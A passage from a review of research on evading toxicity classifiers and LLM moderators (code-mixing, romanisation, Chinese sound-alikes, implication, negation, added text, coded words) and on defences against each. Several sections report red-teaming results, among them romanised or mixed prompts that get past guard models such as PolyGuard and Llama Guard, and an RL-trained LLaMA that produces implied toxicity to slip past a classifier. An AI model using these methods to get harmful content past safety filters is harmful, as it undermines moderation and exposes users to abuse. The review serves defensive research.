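Some of the false flags look like the identity-word errors that the 2020 audit found in Perspective. The classifier allowed the sentence "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed version, which kept the group's name in English. It may have detected the identity words but not the harmless meaning of the sentence around them, though the study did not test this explanation.

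As a simple safeguard, Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also scored both the English and the mixed version of each post and sent the post to review whenever the two scores led to different actions. This cut false flags on mixed posts from 10.4% to 4.6% and missed hate from 1.1% to 0.3%, but it added about 175 posts to the review pile. Sending every post with a low-confidence score to review instead produced fewer false flags but more missed hate and more work.

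The rule worked under favourable conditions, because the researchers already had the English original of every mixed post. A real site would have to machine-translate the posts into English, which takes time and introduces errors that the study did not measure. The extra reviews would also mainly delay posts from people who mix languages.

The results depended heavily on the classifier. With MetaHateBERT, which the researchers used without further training, mixing changed 61% of actions and raised false flags from 3% to 44%. Mixing changed none of HateBERT's actions, but only because HateBERT sent every post to review both before and after mixing.

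### Evidence that mixing can hide harm

Other tests suggest that mixing languages does help harmful text get past classifiers. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain et al., 2025) tested classifiers on harmful requests to chatbots, in English and in versions that switch between languages. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. On the mixed-language versions, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.50 for MD-Judge, an open classifier, from 0.54 to 0.33 for Perspective, and from 0.83 to 0.74 for OpenAI's moderation service. It stayed at 0.80 for Llama Guard 3. Both false flags and misses lower F1, but misses probably account for most of the drop, because people wrote the original requests to elicit harmful answers.

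On a second collection, most classifiers did better on mixed text than on full translations. MD-Judge scored 0.83 in English, 0.74 on the mixed version and 0.43 on the translated one. The classifiers may be relying on the English words that remain in the mixed text.

Training a classifier only on English safety data doesn't always lead to a large drop in performance when the language changes. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) report that switching languages lowered the F1 of Aegis 2.0 from 0.87 to 0.46, but that of GuardReasoner only from 0.95 to 0.93. Both are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trained on English safety data. GuardReasoner was trained on four times as many examples and writes out its reasoning before it decides, and either difference could explain its smaller drop.

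All of these mixed texts came from software. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, instead collected prompts that students in Ghana, Nigeria and India wrote to make image generators produce harmful pictures. The researchers scored the code-mixed prompts and their English translations with ShieldGemma and Perspective:

| Decision | ShieldGemma | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |
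| Flagged only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged only when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Passed in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |

ShieldGemma passed the mixed versions of 39% of the prompts it flagged in English, and Perspective passed 25%. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixing can get prompts past safety filters. However, almost as many prompts changed in the opposite direction. Perspective flagged 20.9% of the English versions and 20.6% of the mixed ones, so mixing made almost no difference to the overall rate. In one case, a classifier flagged a prompt asking for a man holding "igiya" but passed the English version, which used "rope".

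The comparison also doesn't show which decisions were right. The researchers had encouraged students to write prompts that looked innocent, so a flag on an English prompt could itself be a false alarm. Whatever the average, unstable decisions still help an attacker who can try several versions and keep the one that passes.

The newest paired test separates the effect of mixing languages from that of romanisation. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) used software to make two more versions of each of 2,049 chatbot prompts in Bangla script. One version kept the same words but wrote them in Latin letters, and the other replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each system passed as safe.

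| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six large language models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Command A+, one of the six | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

Changing the script hid far more unsafe prompts from most systems than changing the words did. Llama Guard 3 was an exception and missed fewer romanised prompts. The language models missed nearly half of the unsafe prompts even in ordinary Bangla, without any disguise.

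Several differences could explain why the Tamil–English study found fewer misses while the others often found more. Its classifier had a wide review band, whereas ShieldGemma labelled texts only as safe or unsafe in the PLACES comparison, so a harmful borderline text could pass. The languages also matter, since a classifier may handle Hindi well and Tamil poorly, and a text that mixes many languages is harder to classify than one that mixes two. Software that swaps individual words also produces different text from bilingual people, who follow grammatical habits about where to switch. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues may have made their test easier by discarding a quarter of the rewritten posts. No study has varied these factors one at a time. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to compare mixed text with matched single-language text and to report results separately by script and by how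 often the writer switches languages.

### Chinese words that sound alike

Sound-alike substitution can work within a single language and script. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so a writer can replace an offensive word with ordinary characters that sound the same, and readers recognize the original word from the sound.

*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this disguise on 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, using a dictionary to replace about 30% of the characters with sound-alikes. This made a word list useless, as expected. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over offensive and harmless sentences, fell from 0.80 to 0.73, and a BERT-type detector's fell from 0.63 to 0.58. These drops are modest, but a dictionary makes predictable substitutions.

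Real users are less predictable. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote that replace words with similar-sounding characters, Latin letters, digits or a combination. Many of the substitutes only roughly match the original, with a different tone or a neighbouring consonant. Three native speakers labelled the posts, and the researchers selected 250 offensive and 250 harmless ones, so the even split doesn't show how common evasion is. The harmless posts were mostly wordplay and typing errors, such as the characters for "Miss Li" (*li jie*) in place of "understand" (*lijie*).

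The best of seven models, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.67. It missed 114 of the 250 offensive posts but wrongly flagged only 19 harmless ones. GPT-4o missed 141 and wrongly flagged 6. Newer models have since replaced both. The posts were all public when the researchers collected them, so the sample may contain few disguises that RedNote's own moderation catches.

Chinese characters made the most effective substitutes. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models, had an F1 of 0.89 on posts with Latin letters but 0.57 on posts with Chinese substitutes. Chinese substitutes can form another sensible sentence, while Latin letters stand out in Chinese text. For example, one insult read literally as a remark about a building sheltered from the wind.

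Asking models to reason step by step made detection worse. GPT-4o then missed 157 offensive posts instead of 141, because it analysed the literal sentence and found nothing offensive in it. Adding pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, beside the characters helped. GPT-4o then missed 125 posts and wrongly flagged 9.

Xiao and colleagues had concluded a year earlier that pinyin lowers accuracy, but their figures are more mixed. Pinyin did not help the three smaller models, while GPT-4o's F1 on disguised sentences rose slightly with it, from 0.73 to 0.74 when the instructions were in Chinese. The two studies' results for GPT-4o therefore agree, and pinyin may help only models that have already learned enough about pronunciation to use it.

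*Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a method that tries to restore disguised toxic words. A program uses a list of toxic words and a map of characters that sound alike to mark each place where the text could contain a disguised word. A language model then judges whether the toxic word fits the context, which should keep the method from replacing every harmless word that sounds like a toxic one. The method needs no training, but it can restore only words on the list.

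### Translation, multilingual training and combined scores

A site can translate every comment into English and score the translation. In the PLACES comparison, translation would have led ShieldGemma to flag 2.13% of prompts that it had passed and to pass 1.57% that it had flagged. Without human labels, we can't tell whether the new decisions were better. Translation also fails on many sound-alikes. For example, a sound-alike spelling of "I don't understand" is translated literally as "I'm not Miss Li".

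For romanised text, a site could restore the original script before scoring. The Bangla results suggest this would help most of the systems tested, provided the conversion is accurate, but would hurt Llama Guard 3. Gupta and colleagues recommend the reverse for general language models, romanising text in other scripts so that English-centred tokenisers handle it better. A site therefore has to test both approaches on its own classifier.

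Defenders can train the classifier itself on many languages. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About three quarters of the examples were machine translations, and the rest were real conversations with chatbots. The larger versions of PolyGuard had the highest F1 on code-switched requests, at 0.89 and 0.90. But the 17 languages did not include Bangla, and PolyGuard let through 60% of the unsafe romanised Bangla prompts.

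Kabir and colleagues trained a much smaller encoder on Bangla prompts in all three forms, and it let through at most 1% of the unsafe test prompts in any form. That figure is probably optimistic. The same software romanised the training and test prompts, so the test lacks the varied spellings of real users. Also, 576 of the 698 safe test prompts were customer-support requests that the researchers generated from product reviews. A classifier could get most of these right by learning to recognise complaints about purchases.

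A site may also want to keep an English toxicity classifier as one source of evidence among several. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (Chebolu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured when such a classifier is reliable on Hindi–English posts. Detoxify caught 98.5% of abusive posts with English profanity but only 6.7% of those with romanised slurs. It also flagged 63% of harmless posts that contained slang or quoted abuse.

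Their system, ToxGate, is meant to learn when to trust each source. An encoder turns the post into a list of numbers, *t*. ToxGate converts each of three outside signals (Detoxify's scores, a classifier for Indian languages and a set of hand-written rules about threats and slurs) into a list of the same length, *u*. It then calculates a gate, *g*, from the post and the signal together. The gate contains values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the signal to add:

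*combined = t + g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + g₃u₃*

A final layer classifies the post from the combined numbers. If a signal is misleading for a certain kind of post, training should push its gate towards 0, so the classification relies on the encoder instead.

ToxGate raised the average F1 only from 0.909 to 0.913 on posts from the same collections as the training data. When Chebolu and colleagues trained on one Hindi–English collection and tested on another, ToxGate raised the average from 0.565 to 0.632. More than half of that gain came from one encoder in one train–test direction, though ToxGate also helped in six of the other seven comparisons.

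There is less evidence that the gates learned when to rely on Detoxify. Their average values stayed near the middle of the range, and in four example posts Detoxify's gate varied only between 0.47 and 0.50. Chebolu and colleagues advise against reading the gates as explanations. On romanised Hindi, ToxGate scored 0.768 and the encoder alone 0.770, so the outside signals did not improve results on the kind of text where Detoxify misses most.

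## Paraphrase, implication, negation and added harmless text

Software can search for the traces left by look-alike letters, vertical words and romanised Tamil. The insult "Did you get dressed in the dark?" has ordinary letters, spelling and layout, so a site has nothing to normalise, strip out or convert before scoring it. To get an insult past a classifier, someone can paraphrase it, imply it, attach it to a negation or surround it with friendly text. Each method exploits a shortcut that classifiers learn from their training data.

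### The same insult in other words

A writer can change "You are an idiot" to "You have the brains of a teapot", which keeps the meaning but removes the word that appeared in thousands of toxic training comments. Researchers often use keywords to find hate speech for their datasets, according to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field. Classifiers trained on these datasets learn to rely on vocabulary and miss hostility expressed without the usual words.

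This shortcut is easiest to see in harmless sentences. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) added a swear word to "You are great", which raised its Perspective score from 0.03 to 0.82. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested a later version on 18 harmless sentences containing swear words, and it flagged all of them. If a swear word can raise the score this much without any hostility, a hostile writer can probably lower it by choosing different words.

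Stronger classifiers depend less on vocabulary. *HateBench* (2025), which tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models, found that subtly worded hate could get past Detoxify, but OpenAI's moderation service and a detector called TweetHate still caught it.

### Implied insults

Implicit toxicity is harm conveyed by implication, without openly abusive words. For example, "Did you get dressed in the dark?" insults someone's clothes, but the reader has to infer the insult. A classifier that has learned to treat the absence of abusive words as a sign of harmlessness will miss it.

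*Latent Hatred* (2021), a paper that introduced a collection of implicit hate speech from Twitter, examined 100 hateful posts that its best BERT model had missed. In 19 of them, the hate lay in the relation between two parts of the text, as in "She's from the north, but she's clever". Another 17 used idioms or colloquial phrases, 15 used irony and 7 were highly metaphorical. A further 15 contained coded symbols, which only some readers understand.

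Piedras and colleagues wrote SASS, a benchmark of 250 short sentences, mostly about kinds of harm that need no abusive words, such as blackmail, sarcasm and sexual harassment. Perspective caught 5% of the toxic sentences. GPT-3, a general language model given only a few labelled examples, caught 52%.

For 15 of the 25 sentences in each toxic category, Piedras and colleagues used only sentences that Perspective had already scored below 0.5, so the 5% doesn't show how easily an ordinary user could have evaded it. On 1,000 randomly chosen tweets from another collection, the two systems performed almost equally, with F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.52. The three researchers also rated the toxicity of their own sentences, some of which are hard to judge out of context. For example, "You shouldn't think that way" could be manipulation or friendly advice.

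### Training a model to imply

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested whether a language model could produce implicit toxicity in quantity. They gave GPT-3.5 remarks that people had written to provoke chatbots and asked for toxic replies without toxic words. Three annotators judged each reply. Perspective missed 97% of the replies they labelled toxic. Davinci003, an OpenAI language model used as a moderator, missed 58%, compared with 11% of the posts from *Latent Hatred*.

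The researchers then trained LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, to do better. They first trained it to imitate GPT-3.5's replies. They then trained a second model to score replies, ranking implied toxicity above both open abuse and harmless text. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to increase LLaMA's reward, which was this score minus a penalty for any toxicity detected by a RoBERTa classifier called BAD.

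| LLaMA-13B | Replies judged toxic | Toxic replies that passed BAD | Toxic replies that passed Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.02% | 64.29% | 58.34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 58.84% | 90.16% | 62.85% |

The success rate rose by 26 points against BAD, which was part of the reward, but by less than 5 against Davinci003, which was not. Against another RoBERTa classifier outside the reward, it rose from 69% to 83%. LLaMA seems to have learned mainly to exploit the errors of one kind of classifier, and Davinci003, a large language model, made fewer of those errors.

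These results are dated, since developers have replaced both Davinci003 and LLaMA-13B several times. Later LLM moderators still have trouble with implication, though studies differ about which kinds. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that moderators have limited ability to detect nuanced hate and implicit bias, and that their performance varies widely. According to *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026), LLMs handle complex metaphors and context well but remain weak on sarcasm. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. The choice of model could explain the disagreement about metaphor, so a site can't assume that a moderator that handles one figure of speech well will handle another well.

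### Insults next to "not"

A classifier that mostly adds up the associations of individual words can misjudge sentences that use negation. It may flag "You are not an idiot" because of the word "idiot", and miss the insult in "You're not exactly Einstein" because "Einstein" has positive associations. Only the second kind of mistake helps someone evade moderation, but the best-known tests measure the first.

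Alexiou and Mertoguno inserted "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments from Jigsaw's data. Perspective scored only about 0.3% of the results as harmless. The researchers then built a program around Perspective that treats "not" as a logical operator. It splits a sentence into negated and ordinary parts and asks Perspective to score each part. If a negated part scores above 0.5, the program replaces its score *t* with 1 − *t*. It then averages the parts, weighting each by its share of the words:

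*sentence score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ*

Here *s* is a part's score after any reversal, and *w* is its share of the words. This lowered the score of a sentence ending in "you are not an idiot" from 0.80 to about 0.11. The two best versions of the program correctly classified between 82% and 87% of the comments as harmless.

However, people don't always use "not" as a logical operator. "I'm not saying you're an idiot, but your dog has better ideas" is still an insult. The program would reverse the score of the insulting part and, if the rest scored low, pass the whole sentence. A repair for false alarms could therefore make evasion easier. The test could not have detected this problem, because it counted "harmless" as the right answer for every comment. That answer was doubtful for some comments. Alexiou and Mertoguno mention one in which their method for creating the test sentences negated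 two words and left other highly toxic ones unchanged.

### Friendly words around an insult

"What a lovely garden, you idiot, and such beautiful roses" is still an insult, but most of its words are pleasant. If a classifier weighs all the words together, the pleasant ones count as evidence against toxicity. Gröndahl and colleagues point out that this is reasonable for many kinds of text but wrong for abuse. Hateful material added to an ordinary comment makes it hateful, and adding more ordinary text needn't make it acceptable.

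They appended between 10 and 50 random common words to hateful texts and tested seven classifiers of the time. On the hateful texts, one neural network's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.27, and two character-based models fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and 0.50. One classifier hardly changed because most of the non-hateful tweets in its training data were offensive, so ordinary words were not strong evidence that a tweet was non-hateful. Adversarial training brought most of the others close to their original F1.

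In a second experiment, from which the paper takes its title, Gröndahl and colleagues removed all the spaces from the nine phrases of the 2017 attack on Perspective and added the word "love". The scores, originally between 0.88 and 0.99, all fell below 0.40. Alexiou and Mertoguno attribute this result to the word "love", but the missing spaces may have caused much of the drop, since the two changes were never tested separately.

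Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested added text separately from altered letters. In one test, they copied harmless phrases from a comment to its end. Separately, they scrambled, replaced or misspelled the toxic words. The table shows the share of toxic comments that a BERT classifier caught.

| Change | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
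| None | 91% | 72% |
| Added text only | 88% | 65% |
| Altered letters only | 61% | 31% |
| Both | 60% | 34% |

In tests by Kurita and colleagues, often cited for cutting a classifier's recall by more than half, nearly all of BERT's loss came from altered letters rather than added text. They explain that altering a toxic word removes the signal, while extra text only dilutes it. Human readers still recognized the abuse. Ten people rated 200 comments, half of them toxic, and the researchers found no significant difference in toxicity between the original and altered versions.

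BERT therefore resisted added text much better than the classifiers of 2018, although repeated phrases are an easier test than 50 unrelated words. Harmless text can fool a classifier more effectively when it breaks up the message, as in Yang and colleagues' attack, which scattered harmful words through a friendly review.

### When a rewrite stops being toxic

A polite rewrite of a toxic comment is an evasion only if it still conveys the harmful message. For example, "People like you don't belong here" might become "You might be happier somewhere else", which a classifier may pass even though the message is the same. A classifier may also pass "I don't think that will work" as a rewrite of "That's a damn stupid idea", but this is not an evasion, because the harm was in the wording that the rewrite removed.

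Programs that search only for wording that gets past a classifier tend to drift towards harmless text. Wen and colleagues showed this when they repeated their reinforcement learning without the model that rewarded implied toxicity, leaving LLaMA to earn its reward mainly by getting past BAD. The share of replies that annotators judged toxic fell from 58.84% to 20.90%. The attack success rate, averaged over five classifiers, stayed at about 86% because it measures only the share of toxic replies that go undetected. Multiplying the two figures gives a better idea of what an attacker would gain. About 51% of all replies were both toxic and undetected with the full reward, compared with about 18% without the implied-toxicity model.

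Language models also soften text without being asked. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing slurs, slang and other sensitive expressions, three times each. They gave it no instructions about tone, and it refused only 232 of about 70,000 requests. Ten native speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale (polite, informal, derogatory, taboo), without knowing which were which. Only 37.9% of the derogatory sentences and 15.6% of the taboo ones stayed at the same level after paraphrasing. More than half of the derogatory sentences became informal or polite.

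If a researcher had such a model paraphrase abuse and counted every text that passed, the count would include many texts that no longer needed flagging. But the four levels mainly describe language, so "You might be happier somewhere else" could count as polite even when it is hostile. Some of the softened sentences may therefore still be harmful. Automatic checks can't reliably resolve this, since the best of the twelve classifiers that Ferrara and colleagues tried agreed with the linguists on only 55% of sentences.

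For some messages, a harmless paraphrase may not exist. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, note that the human writers who produced an earlier collection of detoxified text could not rewrite every toxic sentence harmlessly while keeping its meaning. The paper's own figures are weaker evidence for this. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 8,276 of 11,905 hateful posts and refused to rewrite the other 3,629, but its refusals may reflect its safety training rather than the lack of a harmless paraphrase.

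If a message is harmful because of what it means, rewording it politely leaves it toxic unless the meaning also changes. Researchers studying evasion therefore need to ask people whether each rewrite still means the same thing and whether it would still hurt the person it is aimed at. Yuan and colleagues put similar questions to GPT-4o-mini. This is cheaper than asking people, but it relies on the kind of model whose judgement is in doubt.

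### Changing only "you"

Another approach changes so little text that hardly any meaning can be lost. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested this on news comments that crowd workers had labelled. They used a fixed rule to replace "you" and "your" with "they", "them" and "their", and had two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the comments before and after the change. The table shows the share of comments the models flagged as toxic. The harmless comments are deep-thread replies that fewer than a fifth of the crowd workers had called toxic.

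| Comments | Haiku, with "you" | Haiku, third person | Sonnet, with "you" | Sonnet, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 74.0% | 65.1% | 78.8% | 70.2% |
| Clearly harmless replies | 28.4% | 19.5% | 33.6% | 21.9% |

Swapping pronouns can produce odd sentences, so Yue and Vance also had Sonnet write two natural paraphrases of each comment with the same meaning, tone and politeness. One kept "you" and the other used the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the harmless replies in the "you" version and 18.1% in the third-person version. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies that had contained no "you" raised the share Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

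Wording alone can therefore change an LLM moderator's decision. Both models seem to have learned to treat direct address as a sign of hostility, a shortcut like the reliance on swear words. Changing the pronoun is a weak attack, since Haiku's flags on toxic comments fell by only about an eighth. Some of those lost flags may also be justified, because "They are an idiot" may no longer insult the person who reads it. The harmless replies are clearer evidence of the shortcut. Haiku's flags fell by 8.9 percentage points on both these replies and the toxic comments, so the pronoun did little to help it tell them apart.

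### Retraining, reasoning and context

The most direct defence is to train the classifier on examples. Wen and colleagues collected 4,000 toxic replies that people had labelled, half from GPT-3.5 and half from the retrained LLaMA, and added them to BAD's training data. The BAD classifier had caught only 10% of LLaMA's toxic replies, and the new one caught 79%. Without the LLaMA examples it still caught 72%, but the two sets of replies were probably similar because LLaMA had started by imitating GPT-3.5. The comparison covers only toxic text, so it doesn't show how many harmless replies the new classifier would flag. It also gives little evidence of how well the classifier would catch implications in a different style, which is a general problem with training on known attacks.

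Other defences try to make the model infer what the writer means. Chen, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Human Explanations for Robust Hate Speech Detection*, trained models to judge whether a post implies a particular stereotype. This improved the models' understanding of the content, but they still had difficulty with implicit intent. Wen and colleagues found that Davinci003 could recognise replies it had missed once they added a handwritten analysis to its prompt. The model could apparently follow the reasoning when someone supplied it, but no site can write an analysis for every comment.

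Asking a model to reason for itself can backfire, as it did when researchers used GPT-4o to detect disguised Chinese insults. Yue and Vance measured Haiku's bias by comparing its flags with the crowd's labels at each level of a thread. Deeper replies address someone more often, so a model that mistakes address for abuse will flag more replies at deeper levels. With the ordinary prompt, Haiku's trend exceeded the crowd's by 1.24 percentage points per level. With extended thinking, the gap grew to 2.07 points. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also widened the gap, by 0.26 points.

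A classifier that sees each comment alone can't reliably detect harm that depends on the previous comment. A reply such as "I couldn't agree more" is harmful only if it follows something harmful, and annotators classed 23% of the toxic replies from Wen's retrained LLaMA as agreement of this kind. But showing an AI moderator the previous comment doesn't ensure that it will use the comment well. In Yue and Vance's study, this widened the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level among replies. By contrast, in a subset of the comments, human raters who saw the previous comment called only 1.2% of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who had seen each reply alone.

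Background facts can also mislead. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes ways of adding such facts to a post before a model classifies it. For a post about Donald Trump and foreign workers' visas, one method added the definition of "trump card".

### Criticism and quotation

Any moderator that looks for implied contempt will also find it in legitimate criticism. For example, "The minister has never let a fact get in the way" is both an implied insult and an ordinary political comment. The wording doesn't determine which of the two should matter to a site, so the site has to state in its policy whether it protects public figures from ridicule.

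People who report abuse face a similar risk. "You called me an idiot yesterday" repeats the insult and addresses someone directly, and classifiers tend to give both cues too much weight. Quoted abuse also caused some of Detoxify's false positives on Hindi–English posts.

Current LLM moderators already err in this direction. Haiku flagged 22% of the news comments in Yue and Vance's study and Sonnet flagged 27% of a sample, while the crowd called less than 8% toxic. Haiku even flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't remove the bias against direct address. When Yue and Vance let seven language models flag only as many comments as the crowd did, all seven still flagged harmless comments with at least four words such as "you" or "your" 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as harmless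 comments with none.

A site that removes every comment suspected of implying abuse would therefore silence many people who are only arguing with each other. It could instead automatically remove only open abuse and send suspected cases of implied abuse to a human moderator, along with the comments they reply to. Reviewing them would take moderators time, and harmful comments would stay visible until they were reviewed, unless the site hid all the suspected comments in the meantime, including the harmless ones.

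## Coded words whose meaning only some readers know

A moderator can often work out what an insult implies from the comments around it, but not when the insult depends on a private meaning. Suppose pupils on a school forum start calling an unpopular classmate "the kettle". "The kettle is boiling again" then mocks a real person, but anyone outside the group sees a remark about tea. The classifier receives every word intact and may process the sentence correctly, but nothing in the sentence identifies "the kettle" as the classmate.

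A reader can work out an implied insult such as "Did you get dressed in the dark?" from general knowledge about clothes, but can learn the coded meaning of "kettle" only by being told or by seeing the word used many times. Better reasoning alone therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier also needs information that may not have existed when its developers trained it.

### Algospeak, euphemisms and dog whistles

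Algospeak is the substitute wording people use to avoid real or imagined filtering, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "dead". Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, point out that its users want a broad audience to understand them and only the moderation software to miss the meaning. Many of them have nothing abusive to say. Someone writing about a brother's suicide may choose "unalived" fearing that the platform will hide the post, and people discussing sex education or politics use algospeak for the same reason.

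Euphemisms for banned goods or acts are ordinary words with a second meaning, such as "pot" for marijuana. People who use them may not be hiding anything, since "pot" may be the usual word on a forum about drugs, as Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) note in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*. These words mostly help people get past lists of banned terms rather than toxicity classifiers. Sentences that named a drug averaged only 0.21 on Perspective, and replacing the name with a euphemism lowered the average to 0.18.

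A dog whistle has one meaning for the public and another for insiders. The Swedish word *återvandring* ("re-migration") suggests that people return voluntarily to the country they came from, but insiders understand it as deportation. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025) studied this word and two others. Unlike algospeak, a dog whistle hides its meaning from most people as well as from software, and if challenged, the writer can always claim to have meant the public sense. Sending doubtful posts to a human moderator therefore helps less than with other disguises.

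### From coinage to replacement

A new coded term is nearly useless until it spreads, because hardly anyone understands it. Fillies and colleagues tested this trade-off between avoiding moderation and being understood on false claims about COVID-19, using language models in place of both readers and moderators. When they put unfamiliar code words into the claims, GPT-4o-mini stopped being able to recover the original words sooner than it stopped flagging the claims. Real readers have an advantage over the model, because members of a forum may have seen the code word before.

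Boholm and colleagues traced how this might happen on two Swedish forums between 2010 and 2024. Flashback has a strong anti-immigrant undercurrent, while Familjeliv ("family life") is mostly about parenting and everyday matters. They used a survey in which 900 Swedes had replaced suspected dog whistles with words of the same meaning, which showed how insiders understood the terms. For each quarter, they measured how closely posts containing a term resembled the insiders' replacements. Changes on Flashback helped predict later changes on Familjeliv, but not the other way round.

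If this pattern is general, moderators of a family forum could get early warning from a more radical one. But the evidence is limited, because the study covered only three terms. One of them, *globalist*, appeared just 122 times on Familjeliv over the whole period, so the researchers had to fill in values for the quarters when it didn't appear. Users of both forums may also have been reacting to the same news at different speeds.

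Moderators can add a term to a list only after someone has noticed it, and by then people have been using it for a while. They also have to work out what it means and decide which uses break the rules. Once posts start to disappear, users can easily switch to another word, and moderators have to start again.

A trained model also lags behind new coded words, because its knowledge stops at a certain date. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, give the example of "spring mountain philosophy", a Chinese expression that mocks people who scheme at the expense of their group. The expression dates from a televised gala in February 2024. The language model Qwen2.5-7B, whose knowledge ends in October 2023, made up a meaning for it and misjudged the sentence that contained it.

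Coded terms become less effective as more people learn them, because moderators are more likely to know them and the next model's training data is more likely to explain them. Once newspapers have explained a dog whistle, its users also have a harder time denying what they meant. In Cui and colleagues' tests, models did best on terms from folk culture, which have probably been around longest, and worst on terms from films and television, which tend to be recent.

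A coded word usually keeps its ordinary meaning after its hidden one becomes known. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for words that had gained a derogatory sense but remained in ordinary use. They started from more than 20,000 entries in existing lists of abusive words and checked candidates against newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. The 19 words they kept, including "snowflake", have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones between them. A list that contains only the words themselves can't distinguish derogatory uses from neutral ones.

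### Finding words that fit a banned word's place

Zhu and colleagues designed a program that suggests euphemisms without needing any known ones to start from. It relies on the fact that a substitute tends to appear in the same kinds of sentence as the word it replaces. Imagine a forum that bans ticket sales, where sellers have started to write "cupcakes" instead of "tickets". The program would proceed as follows:

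1. It collects every sentence that contains "tickets" and blanks out the word, as in "Two ___ for Saturday's concert, front row".
2. A BERT model, which the researchers have trained further on the forum's own posts, guesses the missing word. If "tickets" is not among its five best guesses, the program discards the sentence. "I can't find my ___" would go, because almost anything fits.
3. For each remaining sentence, BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, *p*, of filling the blank.
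4. The program adds up each word's probabilities over all *n* sentences and ranks the words by their totals:

*score = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ*

"Cupcakes" should rank high because BERT's training data includes posts about concerts that use the word. "Seats" should also rank high, so a moderator has to tell the two apart.

The researchers tested the program on posts from Reddit, the social network Gab and other sites, and compared its suggestions with published lists of slang.

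| Topic | Posts | Correct in top 10 | Correct in top 100 | Correct in top 100 without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 5 | 36 | 26 |
| Weapons | 310,898 | 4 | 20 | 15 |
| Sexuality | 2,894,869 | 7 | 19 | 15 |

A moderator who read 100 suggestions would have found between 19 and 36 listed euphemisms. The true number was probably higher, because the lists were incomplete. The researchers looked at ten drug suggestions that had been counted as wrong and judged that only five of them were. A second program, designed to identify what each euphemism meant, picked the right drug out of 33 in 20% of cases, which is far better than chance (3%) but not good enough to act on.

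The method can suggest only words in BERT's vocabulary, so it might find "cupcakes" but not a newly invented word, a new spelling or a phrase. The researchers also couldn't measure how many euphemisms it missed.

For toxicity, the method's more serious limitation is that it worked poorly on hate speech, producing many false matches for racial slurs in preliminary experiments. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because people use slurs loosely, in the same places as general swear words, whereas "pot" always means one drug.

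In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) later tested this method and other early ones on dog whistles. They gave each method a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and had it search for the rest. The scores, which combine precision and recall, were below 10 out of 100. On about 300,000 posts from Gab, one version of Zhu and colleagues' method made roughly 700 suggestions for each correct one.

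Sasse and colleagues' system, EarShot, compares whole posts instead of the gaps left by single words. It finds the posts closest in meaning to those with known dog whistles, then uses a language model or a keyword program to pick out suspicious terms. This raised scores by 2 to 20 points, depending on the collection. EarShot still needs known dog whistles to start from, and it would probably miss a term that people use in posts unlike the ones containing those dog whistles.

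### Asking which meaning a writer intended

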